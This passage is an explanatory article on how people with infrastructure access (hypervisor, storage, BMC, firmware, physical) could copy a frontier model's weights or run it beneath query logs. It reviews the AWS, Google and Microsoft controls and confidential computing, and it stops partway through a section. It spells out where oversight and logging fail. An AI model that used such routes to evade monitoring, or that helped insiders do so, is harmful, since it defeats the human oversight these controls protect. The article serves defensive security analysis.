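# Infrastructure Access to AI Models: Hypervisors, Firmware, Consoles and Data Centers Beneath Software Access Controls

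## The layers beneath an AI lab's permissions and logs

Infrastructure access to an AI model is access through the machines that hold the model rather than the software built for using it. Companies that develop the most capable models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, govern ordinary use through logins, permissions, approvals and a log of queries. These application-level controls are programs that run on servers, and people have to maintain the servers, storage, networks and buildings. An infrastructure insider is anyone who does this work, whether employed by the AI developer, a cloud company or a contractor. Depending on the job, an infrastructure insider may be able to copy or run a model without going through the permission checks or appearing in the query log.

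### What weights are, and where a copy of them lives

A trained model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly using huge amounts of data, and the trained model then uses them to compute each answer from its input. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model to the public in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and the files total 1.56 terabytes, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). The whole model would fit on one ordinary two-terabyte drive.

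According to RAND (2024), a policy research organization, anyone who has a model's weights needs only two more things to use it: knowledge of its architecture, which is hard to keep secret, and enough computing power to run it. RAND estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

A copy of a model is normally readable in main memory and in the accelerators' memory. In the other places it passes through, whether it is readable depends on who can use the encryption keys.

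A training job periodically saves the model's current weights to a storage system as a checkpoint, so that a crash does not erase weeks of work. Storage systems commonly encrypt their data, which helps protect it from someone who steals a drive. Encryption helps much less against an administrator, because the system decrypts the file for any request it accepts as authorized. When the developer puts the model into service, each serving machine fetches the weights, often to its own disk, where encryption has the same limitation.

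The weights are loaded from disk into main memory, where they are usually no longer encrypted. *AMD Memory Encryption* (Kaplan, Powell and Woller, 2021), a white paper from the chipmaker AMD, described unencrypted data in memory as typical and within reach of unauthorized administrators or hardware probes. The weights finally go into the memory of the accelerators, the chips (often GPUs) that do the arithmetic. A large model must be split across several of them.

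Techniques for computing on encrypted values exist, but in their white paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic judged them too immature for AI models at scale. A model's weights therefore must be decrypted somewhere while it runs, and protective hardware can only limit who else can see them there.

Copies of the weights also remain after they are no longer needed. The same white paper warns that insecure backups may expose what a well-guarded serving system keeps confidential. Drives also wear out or go back to a vendor. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), a publication of the US standards institute NIST, defines proper cleaning as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort", so whether a drive counts as clean depends on how much effort someone might put into recovering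 the data. One common method destroys the encryption key and leaves the encrypted data on the drive, which works only if the drive had encrypted everything from the start. Some copies never go through this process. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the practice would probably decline.

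### Why the query log misses what happens below it

In an ordinary request, a customer or employee sends a prompt, a gateway checks who is asking, and a permission check decides whether that person may use the model. The request then goes to the model server, the program that has the weights loaded and computes the reply. The application records the user, the time and perhaps the text in the query log. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of the chipmaker's guidance for protected deployments, makes the application developer responsible for the gateway, authorization and logging, and a platform operator responsible for the host machines, firmware, storage and network.

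The application logs the requests it receives. Copying the weight file out of storage involves no request to the application, so it doesn't appear in that log. Somebody who starts a second model server on a spare machine can query the same model through a program with a different log, or none. In cloud services, this kind of duplication is a routine administrative task. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that even where operators cannot log in to a customer's machines, there is typically still a control plane, a set of administrative interfaces for shutting down, reconfiguring or duplicating services.

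Actions at these lower levels do leave traces, but in other places, and the teams that take the actions often keep the records of them.

### Down the stack

As Kaplan and colleagues explain, computers have traditionally given highly privileged code full access to its own resources and to those of all less privileged code. The permission check and the query log are among the least privileged programs on the machine.

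The layer directly beneath a lab's permissions and logs consists of the host operating system, which runs programs on one server, and the orchestration software (commonly Kubernetes), which assigns jobs to servers. An administrator at this level can normally read a job's files and memory and start new jobs. The orchestration software keeps fairly good records. CoreWeave, which rents out GPU servers, offers customers audit logs of the control plane, logs from each machine and GPU utilization figures.

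A hypervisor is software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. NIST (2018) compares it to an ordinary operating system, except that it isolates whole virtual machines rather than programs, and says it must mediate access to memory, storage and devices to do so. A hypervisor can therefore normally read the memory of every virtual machine it hosts. It also routinely takes snapshots of running machines and moves them between servers.

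Storage administration gives narrower access, covering checkpoints, served copies and backups. Because storage does not compute anything, a person with only this access can copy a model but not run it.

Most servers carry a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board that lets staff control the machine remotely and repair it when the operating system has crashed. According to the US signals intelligence agency, the NSA (2023), a BMC runs independently of the operating system and keeps working even when the server is shut down. The agency warned that an attacker who controls a BMC can manipulate data on any attached storage and disable security features. Console access is a simpler alternative, in which staff use a keyboard and screen or a serial line connected directly to the machine, either in person or over a management network. Their login determines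 what they can do through the console.

Firmware is the low-level code stored inside hardware components such as processors, accelerators, network cards and drives. It runs before and beneath the operating system. Hardware makers write it and the operator of the machines installs the updates, so few people can change it, but a change can affect everything above it. Outsiders have also examined it less than other software. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND work on model weights, said that GPU firmware usually goes unaudited.

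The lowest layer is the hardware itself, housed in a guarded building. CoreWeave's *Security & Compliance* describes biometric entry for data center staff, escorts for vendors, a digital door log and cameras at each cage and aisle. Door logs and camera footage can place a technician at a rack at a given time, but they don't show what data was on a drive the technician replaced.

The table covers the normal case, in which the hardware does not encrypt running workloads. Its last column lists records that each layer can produce, whether or not anyone keeps or reads them.

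| Layer | What it is for | Who holds access | Read weights? | Run a job? | Separate record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration and host operating system | Assigning jobs to servers and running them | Cluster and system administrators | Yes, from disk and memory | Yes | Control-plane audit log, machine logs, GPU utilization |
| Hypervisor | Dividing a server into virtual machines | Virtualization engineers | Yes, from main memory | Yes, in a new or duplicated virtual machine | Log of virtual machines started, copied or moved |
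| Storage administration | Keeping checkpoints, served copies and backups | Storage and backup administrators | Yes, if they can also use the keys | No | Storage access log, key-use log |
| BMC and console | Remote control and repair | Hardware operations and support staff | Indirectly, through control of the server and its drives | Indirectly, for the same reason | BMC event log, console session log |
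| Firmware | Starting and operating components | Hardware makers, firmware teams | Potentially | Potentially | Signed measurements of the installed code |
| Physical hardware | Housing, power, replacement of parts | Technicians, guards, vendors' repair staff | From unencrypted drives; from memory only with special equipment | Not without console or other access | Door log, cameras, parts inventory, power meters |

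### Whose staff hold these layers

Who has infrastructure access depends on how the developer gets its machines. A developer that rents virtual machines leaves the hypervisor and everything beneath it to the compute provider, the company that owns or runs the servers. NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, written for cloud companies that use its designs, makes those companies responsible for everything from the host operating system and virtualization layer down to the security of the building, while the tenant manages its application software. The infrastructure insiders are therefore mostly the provider's people, and NVIDIA lists the kinds of access that matter as host, hypervisor, storage, network, data center and support. The developer has some insiders too, since its own cloud administrators can duplicate machines and storage volumes through the control plane.

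A customer who rents a bare-metal server gets the whole physical machine, with no provider hypervisor beneath the customer's software. Oracle says it installs no software on these servers and that customers control everything from the operating system up. CoreWeave also works without a hypervisor, and Spectro Cloud's *What the AI labs already know about bare metal Kubernetes* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral among CoreWeave's customers.

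"Bare metal" servers run without a hypervisor, which closes one route to the weights, but the provider can still control much of the system. How many other routes remain depends on the provider. CoreWeave maintains the operating system image and GPU drivers, runs the scheduler and storage systems, and handles repairs and returns to vendors. Each server also has a processing card that runs its own Linux system independently of the host, which CoreWeave uses to start the server over the network and enforce security policy.

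The provider's insiders include staff such as bare-metal support engineers. CoreWeave advertised for one to investigate customers' problems, direct technicians' work on the hardware, and develop "a deep understanding of customer workloads". The company's rule allows employees to access customer data only as critical operations require. This is sensible, but the rule's strength depends on who decides what is critical.

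In a developer's own data center, every layer belongs to one company. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on two clusters of 24,576 GPUs each, built on hardware of its own design, according to Spectro Cloud. No cloud provider's staff have access to the layers beneath the developer's software, though hardware vendors and contractors may still come in for repairs. More of the developer's own employees have that access instead. One organization also holds all the records, which makes them easier to compare, but no outside party has a copy if the people misusing the machines are senior enough to control the logs.

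In practice, developers mix these arrangements. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement by OpenAI that nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft received the weights of its unreleased models. By November 2025 Anthropic had partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft and used several families of chips, according to Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Each new site adds people, and Jang writes that the weakest chip or data center in such a mix limits how safe the weights are.

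Nevo's arithmetic for Rodriguez and Harris shows how much the number of people matters. If 50 employees can read the weights and the head of the lab is 98 percent sure of each, the chance that all 50 prove trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. That leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of at least one leak. The 98 percent is an illustration rather than a measurement, and the calculation assumes that each person's conduct is independent of the others'. Because every person with access adds to the risk, a list of trusted researchers is incomplete if it omits the storage team.

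### Copying weights and running unapproved jobs

One harm that infrastructure access makes possible is the copying of a model's weights. Whoever takes them can run the model elsewhere, where the developer can't monitor it. The size of the weights helps the defender. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes that nobody can memorize terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation, and that such large files are harder to move out unnoticed, whether over the main network or the management network.

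The other harm is an unapproved job, in which someone runs the model on the developer's own chips for a purpose nobody authorized. The weights stay in place, and monitoring outgoing traffic may reveal nothing unusual because text answers are tiny. But the job occupies accelerators and draws power for as long as it runs, while copying the weights has to succeed only once.

Defenses against leaks of a model's weights can fail to prevent unapproved use of the model. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require reading its full weights, so a developer can put them behind interfaces that answer queries and resist copying. This reduces the number of people who could leak the weights, but someone authorized to start jobs could still use the interface for an unapproved purpose.

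Secret use of a model raises concerns about power as well as theft. A model that can do the work of many skilled people lets whoever runs it manage without them. This removes an old check on misconduct, since people whose help a project needs can refuse or tell someone. Approvals and query logs restore part of that check by letting others in the company see what the model is doing and for whom. But if a few insiders can run a frontier model beneath the logging layer, they can do so without the knowledge of their colleagues, board or government. Thiergart worried that after a theft nobody controls who uses these models or for what purpose, and the same worry applies to insiders who secretly use a model without stealing it.

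There are five competing views on how to secure these layers. Cloud providers say their controls already keep their staff away from customer data. Supporters of confidential computing, which uses hardware to encrypt and isolate a running workload, want to encrypt the model weights so that whoever runs the machine can't read them. Others think only a purpose-built data center is secure enough, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design meant to withstand the most advanced state attackers. Supporters of compute reconciliation would compare existing machines' measured power use and activity with the list of approved jobs. Still others would limit administrators' rights and require a second person to approve sensitive actions.

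## The view that cloud providers' own controls keep staff away from customer data

The case for trusting cloud providers starts with their incentives. They make money from customers who put sensitive data on their machines, and they gain nothing from staff being able to read it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have spent years removing or restricting staff access, and their published designs go well beyond rules against looking at customer data.

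The argument can hold even if some access is possible. Security engineers call safeguards that make up for a weakness nobody can remove "compensating controls". For example, somebody has to be able to open a server to repair it, but the provider can encrypt the drives, put an alarm on the case and admit technicians only when a repair is needed. A thief then has to get past several controls, and the people who run them may notice.

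Nevo's example of 50 employees, each 98 percent likely to be trustworthy, gives a rough idea of how much requiring two people for every sensitive action could reduce the risk of theft. If each employee can act alone, the risk is about 64 percent. With the two-person rule, a theft takes two bad employees, and the chance that the 50 include at least two is 1 − 0.98^50 − 50 × 0.02 × 0.98^49, or about 26 percent. The true risk would be lower, because the two would also have to find each other. But this reduction assumes that an honest second person recognizes a harmful request. If approvers can't, one bad employee is enough and the risk is again about 64 percent.

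### Amazon: no login to the host

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, makes the strongest claim of the three companies. It says nobody has any way to log in to the servers that host customers' virtual machines, read the memory of those virtual machines, or read customers' encrypted disks.

These servers use Amazon's Nitro System, which has three main parts according to AWS (2024). Nitro Cards, which are processing boards separate from the main board, control the server and handle its storage and network traffic. A security chip protects the server's firmware from unauthorized changes. The third part is a deliberately small hypervisor. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, the AWS engineer Liguori wrote that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system, while Nitro has no all-powerful administrator account.

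An operator who has to work on a server sends it a command from a fixed list. AWS hired the security firm NCC Group to review this arrangement, and Redford and Kuan (2023) described how it works in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*. The operator first gets a short-lived token that establishes who they are and which commands and machines they may use. The server makes its own check before acting. The system logs every request, including those it refuses, and a quota limits how many machines an operator can affect in a given period. None of the commands gives access to customer data.

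This makes subtle faults harder to fix. When the fixed commands aren't enough to diagnose one, AWS engineers can't examine the machine in place and have to reproduce the fault with the customer on separate test hardware.

Nitro's restrictions apply to the host operating system, the hypervisor and encrypted storage, and servers accept only software and firmware that AWS has signed. The claim does not cover disks that a customer chose to leave unencrypted.

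The engineers who write Nitro's software can still change it. According to AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System*, at least one colleague and a senior reviewer must approve each change. An automated pipeline then tests the software, signs it with a key that only the pipeline can use, and releases it in stages. Redford and Kuan say that operators can't deploy code and developers can't use the operators' commands. Under this separation of duties, no single job carries enough power to do the damage. The development team also runs the log of operators' commands, which keeps the log out of operators' hands but gives developers considerable power over both the software and its records.

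Redford and Kuan concluded that Nitro's design fully supported seven claims by AWS, including that no employee can log in to a host. They relied on AWS's documents and interviews with Nitro engineers, and did no hands-on testing. They did not assess the hypervisor, firmware, Nitro Cards or physical security, and said they could not confirm that the system AWS had built matched the design they saw. The review is therefore good evidence that AWS designed a system without staff access, but weak evidence for a mistake-free implementation.

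They also gave no assurance about later policy changes, whether AWS chose to make them or was forced to. Nitro may stop a rogue operator, but AWS's management could still change Nitro.

AWS has since addressed part of what NCC left out. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps virtual machines apart, and a 330,000-line machine-checked proof of its correctness. The proof covers several kinds of programming error and shows that no unauthorized information flows between virtual machines. This is much stronger evidence than a design review, but it applies to only one component and doesn't limit who can replace the code.

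### Google: no acting alone

Google leaves some engineers with powerful access but tries to ensure that nobody can use it alone. One of its main controls applies to programs. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a check built into Borg, the system that assigns jobs to the company's machines:

1. An engineer other than the author reviews and approves the code.
2. An isolated build system turns the code into a program and produces a signed certificate of what went into it.
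3. When someone submits the job, Borg checks the program and its settings against a policy for that service. If they don't comply, Borg refuses to start the job, even if the person submitting it otherwise has permission.
4. If they comply, Borg gives the job the credentials it needs to reach other services and data.

Another check, at least once a day, looks for running jobs that break the current policy.

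This control decides what may run, so it is relevant to unapproved jobs as well as theft. It works at the orchestration layer. In an emergency, an engineer can run unreviewed code by setting a flag and giving a reason, which alerts a central security team and the team that owns the service. Services without sensitive data can have looser policies. Google also says that human review before deployment doesn't suit "iterative development of machine learning code", so it uses other controls there, which it does not specify. At a company that trains frontier models, that exception could cover some of the most sensitive jobs.

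Google says most of its staff no longer have direct command-line access to production machines. They work through a tool that runs safe commands without approval but requires a second authorized person to approve risky ones. An engineer who needs wider powers can request them by giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval, and they typically last less than a day. A few teams that maintain low-level infrastructure keep command-line access, also with approval. Someone can act alone only if a failure has locked everyone out. Google keeps the keys for this emergency access offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records the whole session.

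These limits cover the orchestration software and the host operating system, and Google checks firmware separately when a machine starts. Service owners can still change their own policies through reviewed code, and anyone with access to the offline keys can bypass the approval rule. Google applies the strictest controls to many services, including those that all its products depend on, and says individual services may need more time to adopt the latest controls.

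### Microsoft: asking the customer

Microsoft's engineers have no standing administrator privileges and must request temporary access for each task, according to Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview*. A feature called Customer Lockbox also lets customers decide whether to allow access to their data. Microsoft says the process begins when a support engineer can't solve a problem with ordinary tools and requests elevated permissions. An automated service evaluates the request, and a Microsoft manager may have to approve it. If the work requires direct access to customer data, the customer's designated approvers get an email with a link to the request, and they can read the support ticket before deciding. If they approve, the engineer gets access for a stated period. If nobody responds within four days, the request expires.

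The feature covers services including virtual machines, storage and Microsoft's Kubernetes service, but customers have to turn it on. It controls when staff may use their access but doesn't remove that access. Microsoft runs the system that determines when to ask the customer, and says it won't ask in several cases, including emergencies such as a major outage or security incident, legal demands, and troubleshooting that accidentally exposes an engineer to customer data, for example when a network team captures traffic. Directions on Microsoft (2026) listed the same exceptions in April 2026. Microsoft says that emergencies rarely require customer data and that outside audits check its controls on staff access.

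Google sells a similar feature, Access Approval, with a similar exception. Google says its engineers can reach the data without the customer's approval during an outage, although for supported services the customer can see the access in a log. The exception makes sense for both companies, because a customer whose service is down may not be able to answer an email. But an insider who can declare an emergency, or wait for one, doesn't need the customer's consent.

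### Badges, racks and old drives

Software controls do little to stop someone with physical access to the machine, a threat critics have raised in a dispute over whether cloud executives could take the weights of Anthropic's Claude models. According to AWS's *Nitro System security in context*, staff must pass two-factor checks at least twice to reach a data center floor, visitors are escorted throughout, and AWS logs and audits its employees' entries. AWS also keeps control of storage devices that have held customer data until staff have wiped or destroyed them using methods in NIST's guidelines. These measures deal with intruders and discarded drives, but a technician with a valid reason to be on the floor has already passed the badge checks.

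Google has published more about its defenses against technicians, and some of its planning assumes that an attacker already has legitimate access to the data center floor. It removes or disables exposed ports on its machines, locks the rest in firmware, restricts the management controllers and encrypts stored data. In some locations it also encloses the racks, and Google says it opens these enclosures only to staff with a valid, time-limited reason. Sensors report events such as an opened rack door or server case. If a combination of events looks dangerous, the workloads on the affected machines can stop sensitive services and wipe their data, and the network can cut off the rack.

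Google says an attacker who gets physical access therefore can't extract any data. It has published no test of that claim alongside the description, and the claim holds only if the alarm works and the machine reacts before the attacker gets the data. The design does separate duties well. Permission to open a rack doesn't let a technician log in to the machines in it, and the security teams that investigate suspicious access are separate from the engineering and operations teams. People who issue badges, approve repair tasks, or write the firmware and alarm software could still undo these protections. Google also hosts some of its servers in third-party data centers.

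### Supervisors who could not judge the work

In July 2025 the investigative news organization ProPublica reported on a compensating control that Microsoft had used for nearly a decade. The US Defense Department requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft maintained the department's cloud systems partly with engineers in China and other countries, so it hired Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, to act as intermediaries between those engineers and the systems. The data included the most sensitive category below classified.

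An engineer in China would file a ticket, an escort would pick it up, and the two would meet in a video call. The engineer briefly described the task and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these exchanges a month. The contractor had advertised the job at $18 an hour and up, mainly requiring a clearance and listing technical skills as preferred. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort said. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, agreed that escorts would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something harmful.

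Microsoft answered that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received training, and that an internal review checked requests. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the arrangement, said audit logs and other safeguards kept the risk minimal. Erickson said that escorts provided "a recording and a witness" and that an engineer could disrupt only a limited set of systems. ProPublica found no attack by an escorted engineer but noted that it would be difficult to know whether one had occurred.

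The arrangement had most of the compensating controls that the argument relies on, including screened staff, a second person, logs and internal review. Its weak point was the second person, who couldn't understand what they were approving. NIST's guidance on escorting maintenance workers, which predates the program, required escorts to be "technically qualified".

The same weakness could affect other controls. A customer who gets a Lockbox request can read the ticket and see how long the access will last, but may have no way to judge what the engineer will do with that access. Google's code reviewers can judge better because they are engineers who own the system in question. Nitro's routine maintenance doesn't depend on a supervisor's judgment, because the fixed commands can't return customer data. Changes to Nitro itself still depend on skilled reviewers.

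The customer also didn't know how the control worked. John Sherman, the Defense Department's former chief information officer, told ProPublica he "probably should have known about this". Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement, but ProPublica later obtained a security plan Microsoft had submitted to the department and found no mention of foreign engineers or operations in China.

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems within days of the first story. ProPublica reported that in August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to the company, an investigation into the China-based engineers' work, and a new third-party audit. The department left open whether escorted engineers from other countries might be an acceptable risk. In September, according to ProPublica, it banned vendors from using personnel based in China on its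 systems and required them to keep a record of maintenance by foreign engineers. These rules may reduce the risk of espionage, but they don't make the escorts better able to recognize a harmful command.

Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in its cloud for other government customers. AWS and Google declined to say on the record whether they use escorts, and Oracle didn't respond, so this case doesn't establish how common the practice is.

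### Accelerators, bare metal and AI-only clouds

Frontier models run on accelerator servers, which AWS says Nitro also protects. AWS lists servers with its own Trainium and Inferentia chips and several types of GPU server as covered, and Wilson repeated the general claim in 2026. Amazon includes model weights in the data that the infrastructure operator must be unable to access. Wilson adds that AWS has written its limits on operator access into its service terms. These public commitments are clear, but the outside evidence is more limited because NCC reviewed Nitro's administrative interfaces in general and didn't assess accelerator servers separately.

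AWS has also applied the approach to Bedrock, its service for using models from Anthropic and other developers. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, published in December 2025, Mantle, the software that runs Bedrock's models, has no remote login tools or serial consoles and accepts only signed updates. The parts that handle weights also use attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of what code it is running. By 2026 all Bedrock models ran on Mantle, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*.

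A control that protects a customer's data on a hosted model may not protect the model's weights. Microsoft lists its OpenAI service among those covered by Customer Lockbox, which lets the company renting the use of the model approve or refuse staff requests to see its own prompts and files. That company has no say over who can reach the weights, which belong to someone else.

Bare-metal servers rented from AWS still use part of the Nitro system. All Things Distributed's *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020) explains that the design made the hypervisor optional, so AWS can give a customer direct use of the processor and memory. The Nitro Cards still control the server from outside the main board, and the security chip still protects the firmware. A developer who rents one of these machines does not have to trust Amazon's hypervisor but still has to trust the cards,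 which NCC did not assess.

None of this is evidence about another company's machines. An AI-only cloud such as CoreWeave could have a login to its hosts even though Amazon has none to its own. CoreWeave's rule on customer data limits when staff may use their access, but a developer would need separate evidence of what those staff can technically do, including through the processing card in each server.

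Even if these controls worked perfectly, they would not restrict the AI developer's own staff. AWS acknowledges this in *Isolate data from your own operators*, which advises customers with highly sensitive data to consider locking out their own operators too. If a developer's employee uses valid cloud credentials to copy a disk or secretly start a model server, the provider sees ordinary customer activity. On AWS, Nitro would block Amazon's staff from accessing the secret server, as it does for any other customer workload.

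## The view that weights should be encrypted against whoever runs the machine

With Nitro, a developer has to trust that Amazon built the system it described and will keep it that way. Supporters of confidential computing want to depend on the operator as little as possible. They assume that anyone who runs the machines might be dishonest, or might have lost control of an account to an intruder, and they arrange the hardware so that such a person can't read a running model with ordinary administrative tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic based their design for confidential inference on an attacker who controls every host, network link and storage system around the protected program. (Pattern Labs has since renamed itself Irregular.)

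The protection comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor. The hardware stops even the operating system from reading the TEE's memory and disables debugging tools that could watch or alter a program running there. It can also sign an attestation, a statement identifying the code the TEE is running. A developer can check the attestation before handing over a decryption key, rather than relying on the operator's account of what is on the machine.

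Ordinary processors have offered some form of this protection since 2004, according to Jang, but large models run mostly on GPUs, and the weights have to be readable there. In July 2023, NVIDIA's H100 became the first GPU to support confidential computing.

### How a protected model load works

Before anything runs, the developer encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key service, a system that holds keys and uses them only for callers that satisfy a policy. The encrypted weights can then sit in ordinary cloud storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the exchange with the key service, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reconstructed the GPU's part. Put together, a load on an H100 server goes roughly like this:

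1. As the machine starts, it computes a fingerprint of each piece of software before running it and stores the fingerprints in hardware. Any change to the software produces a different fingerprint. Engineers call this measured boot.
2. The processor starts a confidential virtual machine and gives it an encryption key of its own. The hypervisor can no longer read what the virtual machine writes to its private memory.
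3. Software in the virtual machine asks the GPU for an attestation. The GPU signs it with a key derived from a secret burned into the chip at the factory. The software checks the signature, asks NVIDIA's servers whether the certificates are still valid, and compares the GPU's firmware with NVIDIA's list of correct fingerprints.
4. The virtual machine sends the key service its own attestation and a one-time public key.
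5. The key service compares the attestation with its policy. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key so that only this virtual machine can open it, and sends it back.
6. The virtual machine copies the encrypted weights from storage and decrypts them in its private memory.
7. It encrypts the weights again with a key it shares with the GPU and leaves them in a buffer that both can reach. The GPU fetches them and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory.

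Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) explains that because the key arrives only after the checks, the readable weights never reach the host operating system, the hypervisor or an unauthorized administrator.

The H100 leaves its own memory unencrypted while it computes and relies on a firewall on the chip to block the host from the protected region. Gu and colleagues say that NVIDIA, in its threat model, considers it highly impractical to cut open the chip package and probe the memory inside. For accelerators without such features, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback that attaches the accelerator to a TEE on the main processor. They warn that this is "not airtight", because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted.

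### What each administrator can still see and do

NVIDIA does not want anyone with privileged access to the infrastructure, including hypervisor engineers and support staff, to see the weights, their keys or decrypted memory "through normal platform control". The table applies that aim to each layer, assuming everything works as designed.

| Access | What the person sees | What the person can still do |
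|---|---|---|
| Storage and backups | Encrypted weight files | Copy or delete the files |
| Orchestration | Which jobs run, where and for how long | Delete a job or refuse to schedule it |
| Host operating system and hypervisor | Encrypted memory and GPU traffic, with its timing and size | Stop the virtual machine or start another |
| BMC and firmware | Component settings and versions | Change settings or try to install other firmware, which the checks should expose |
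| Data center floor | The hardware | Switch it off, remove it or attack it physically |
| Key service | Approved software and a record of key releases | Potentially release the key to any program |

Copying the encrypted files still poses some risk, because a thief can keep them in case the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption years later. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list this risk.

Encrypting the weights prevents some unapproved jobs, but not necessarily all of them. An administrator who starts their own model server gets no key for it, because its fingerprint is not on the approved list. But attestation identifies the software, not whether anyone authorized this particular run. A second copy of an approved server, on genuine hardware, could pass the same check unless the policy also limits where and how often the software may run. Every copy includes the permission check and the query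 log if they are part of the approved software, but if they run in a separate gateway, someone may be able to query the second server without going through them.

The key service provides a new record, since every load of the model needs a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each time the key is used to find illicit uses. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when an approved server needs to load the weights.

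### The people who approve software and release keys

Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide a confidential inference system into three components: the inference service, the procedure for preparing the weights, and the environment where engineers build the protected program. Someone could undo the protection through any of them.

The inference service combines the protected program with helper programs that the compute provider runs outside it. The protected program is a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets, so the developer can show its code to everyone concerned. Somebody needs to read the code, because a program that can decrypt the weights can also send them elsewhere.

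Whoever compiles the source code can add something that a person reading the source won't see. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source separately and confirm that they get identical programs. Without such a check, the build team are infrastructure insiders with a route to the weights, even though none of them can log in to a machine that serves the model.

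The weights are also exposed before the serving system receives them. If the developer trained the model on ordinary machines, readable copies exist there, and encrypting a new copy doesn't remove them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the readable copies after encryption, or training the model inside a TEE so that none exist outside it. Their design covers only inference, so a storage administrator on the training cluster may still be able to read the weights even if nobody can read them on the serving system.

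The key service can run in three places, with different people in a position to misuse it:

| Location of the key service | Advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Easiest to set up, often with built-in attestation checks | The provider can technically reach it, and an administrator of the developer's account can change its policy |
| A machine the developer controls | The provider no longer controls the keys | The developer has to build and guard a secure key service, and its own staff run it |
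| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the protected environment | Difficult to engineer, particularly where the TEE has no permanent storage |

For the top two of RAND's security levels, Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's advice as effectively requiring the last option.

A correct key policy offers little protection from the people who can edit it. An administrator who can approve programs can approve one that copies out the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that anyone allowed to edit the key policy can technically decrypt the model. Much of the power that hypervisor and storage administrators had therefore passes to the people who approve software and release keys.

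This is still an improvement if fewer people hold the role. In Nevo's illustration, cutting the number of people with access from 50 to 5 lowers the chance that at least one of them is bad from about 64 percent to 10 percent. NVIDIA's model also separates the jobs. The key-release authority has no administrative access to the hosts by default, and the platform operator has no keys. This separation gives little protection if one senior engineer at the developer can direct both teams.

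When a version of the protected program has a known flaw, staff also have to withdraw its approval as well as stop using it, because it remains dangerous for as long as the key service accepts it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* likewise says release decisions must survive software updates and expired authorizations. It explains the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for recording release conditions, which the company OPAQUE introduced. The format is at an early stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips.

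### Risks outside the guarantee

NVIDIA's threat models for confidential virtual machines and for Kubernetes both list risks that the technology does not protect against, including several from the approved software itself. The model provider may supply a malicious image, the inference code may contain an exploitable flaw, or the application may log prompts and replies where others can read them. The hardware can prove that the expected program is running, but not that the program is trustworthy. NVIDIA says companies usually don't need to inspect each other's source code, though its most demanding customers may still want to.

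The list also includes a compromised attestation or key-release administrator, for the reasons above, and side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from indirect signs such as timing. NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, and demonstrations such as TEE.fail have shown that people with access to the server can carry them out. NVIDIA doesn't promise that the service will stay available, because the operator can always cut the power or block the network. Denial of service doesn't reveal the weights, but it leaves the operator with considerable power over the developer.

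Pattern Labs and Anthropic sort such problems by who can fix them. Systemic risks are inherent in the components a developer buys, such as a flaw in the processor, GPU or encryption, or a malicious change made at the manufacturer. The developer can look for flaws and install patches promptly, but it depends on the vendor to fix them. Introduced risks come from the developer's own system, such as a policy that gives keys to too many programs or a protected program left in debugging mode. The developer can reduce these through good design, audits and attack exercises.

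Systemic flaws occur regularly. Google Cloud's *Release notes* record a vulnerability in firmware for Intel's version of the technology in February 2026 and another affecting AMD's version in April. Google had already fixed the AMD flaw when it posted its notice and was still working on the Intel one. A developer whose key policy accepts only patched versions benefits from the fixes immediately. If the policy still accepts the old firmware, an insider who controls the host may be able to keep running it.

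### How much outsiders can check

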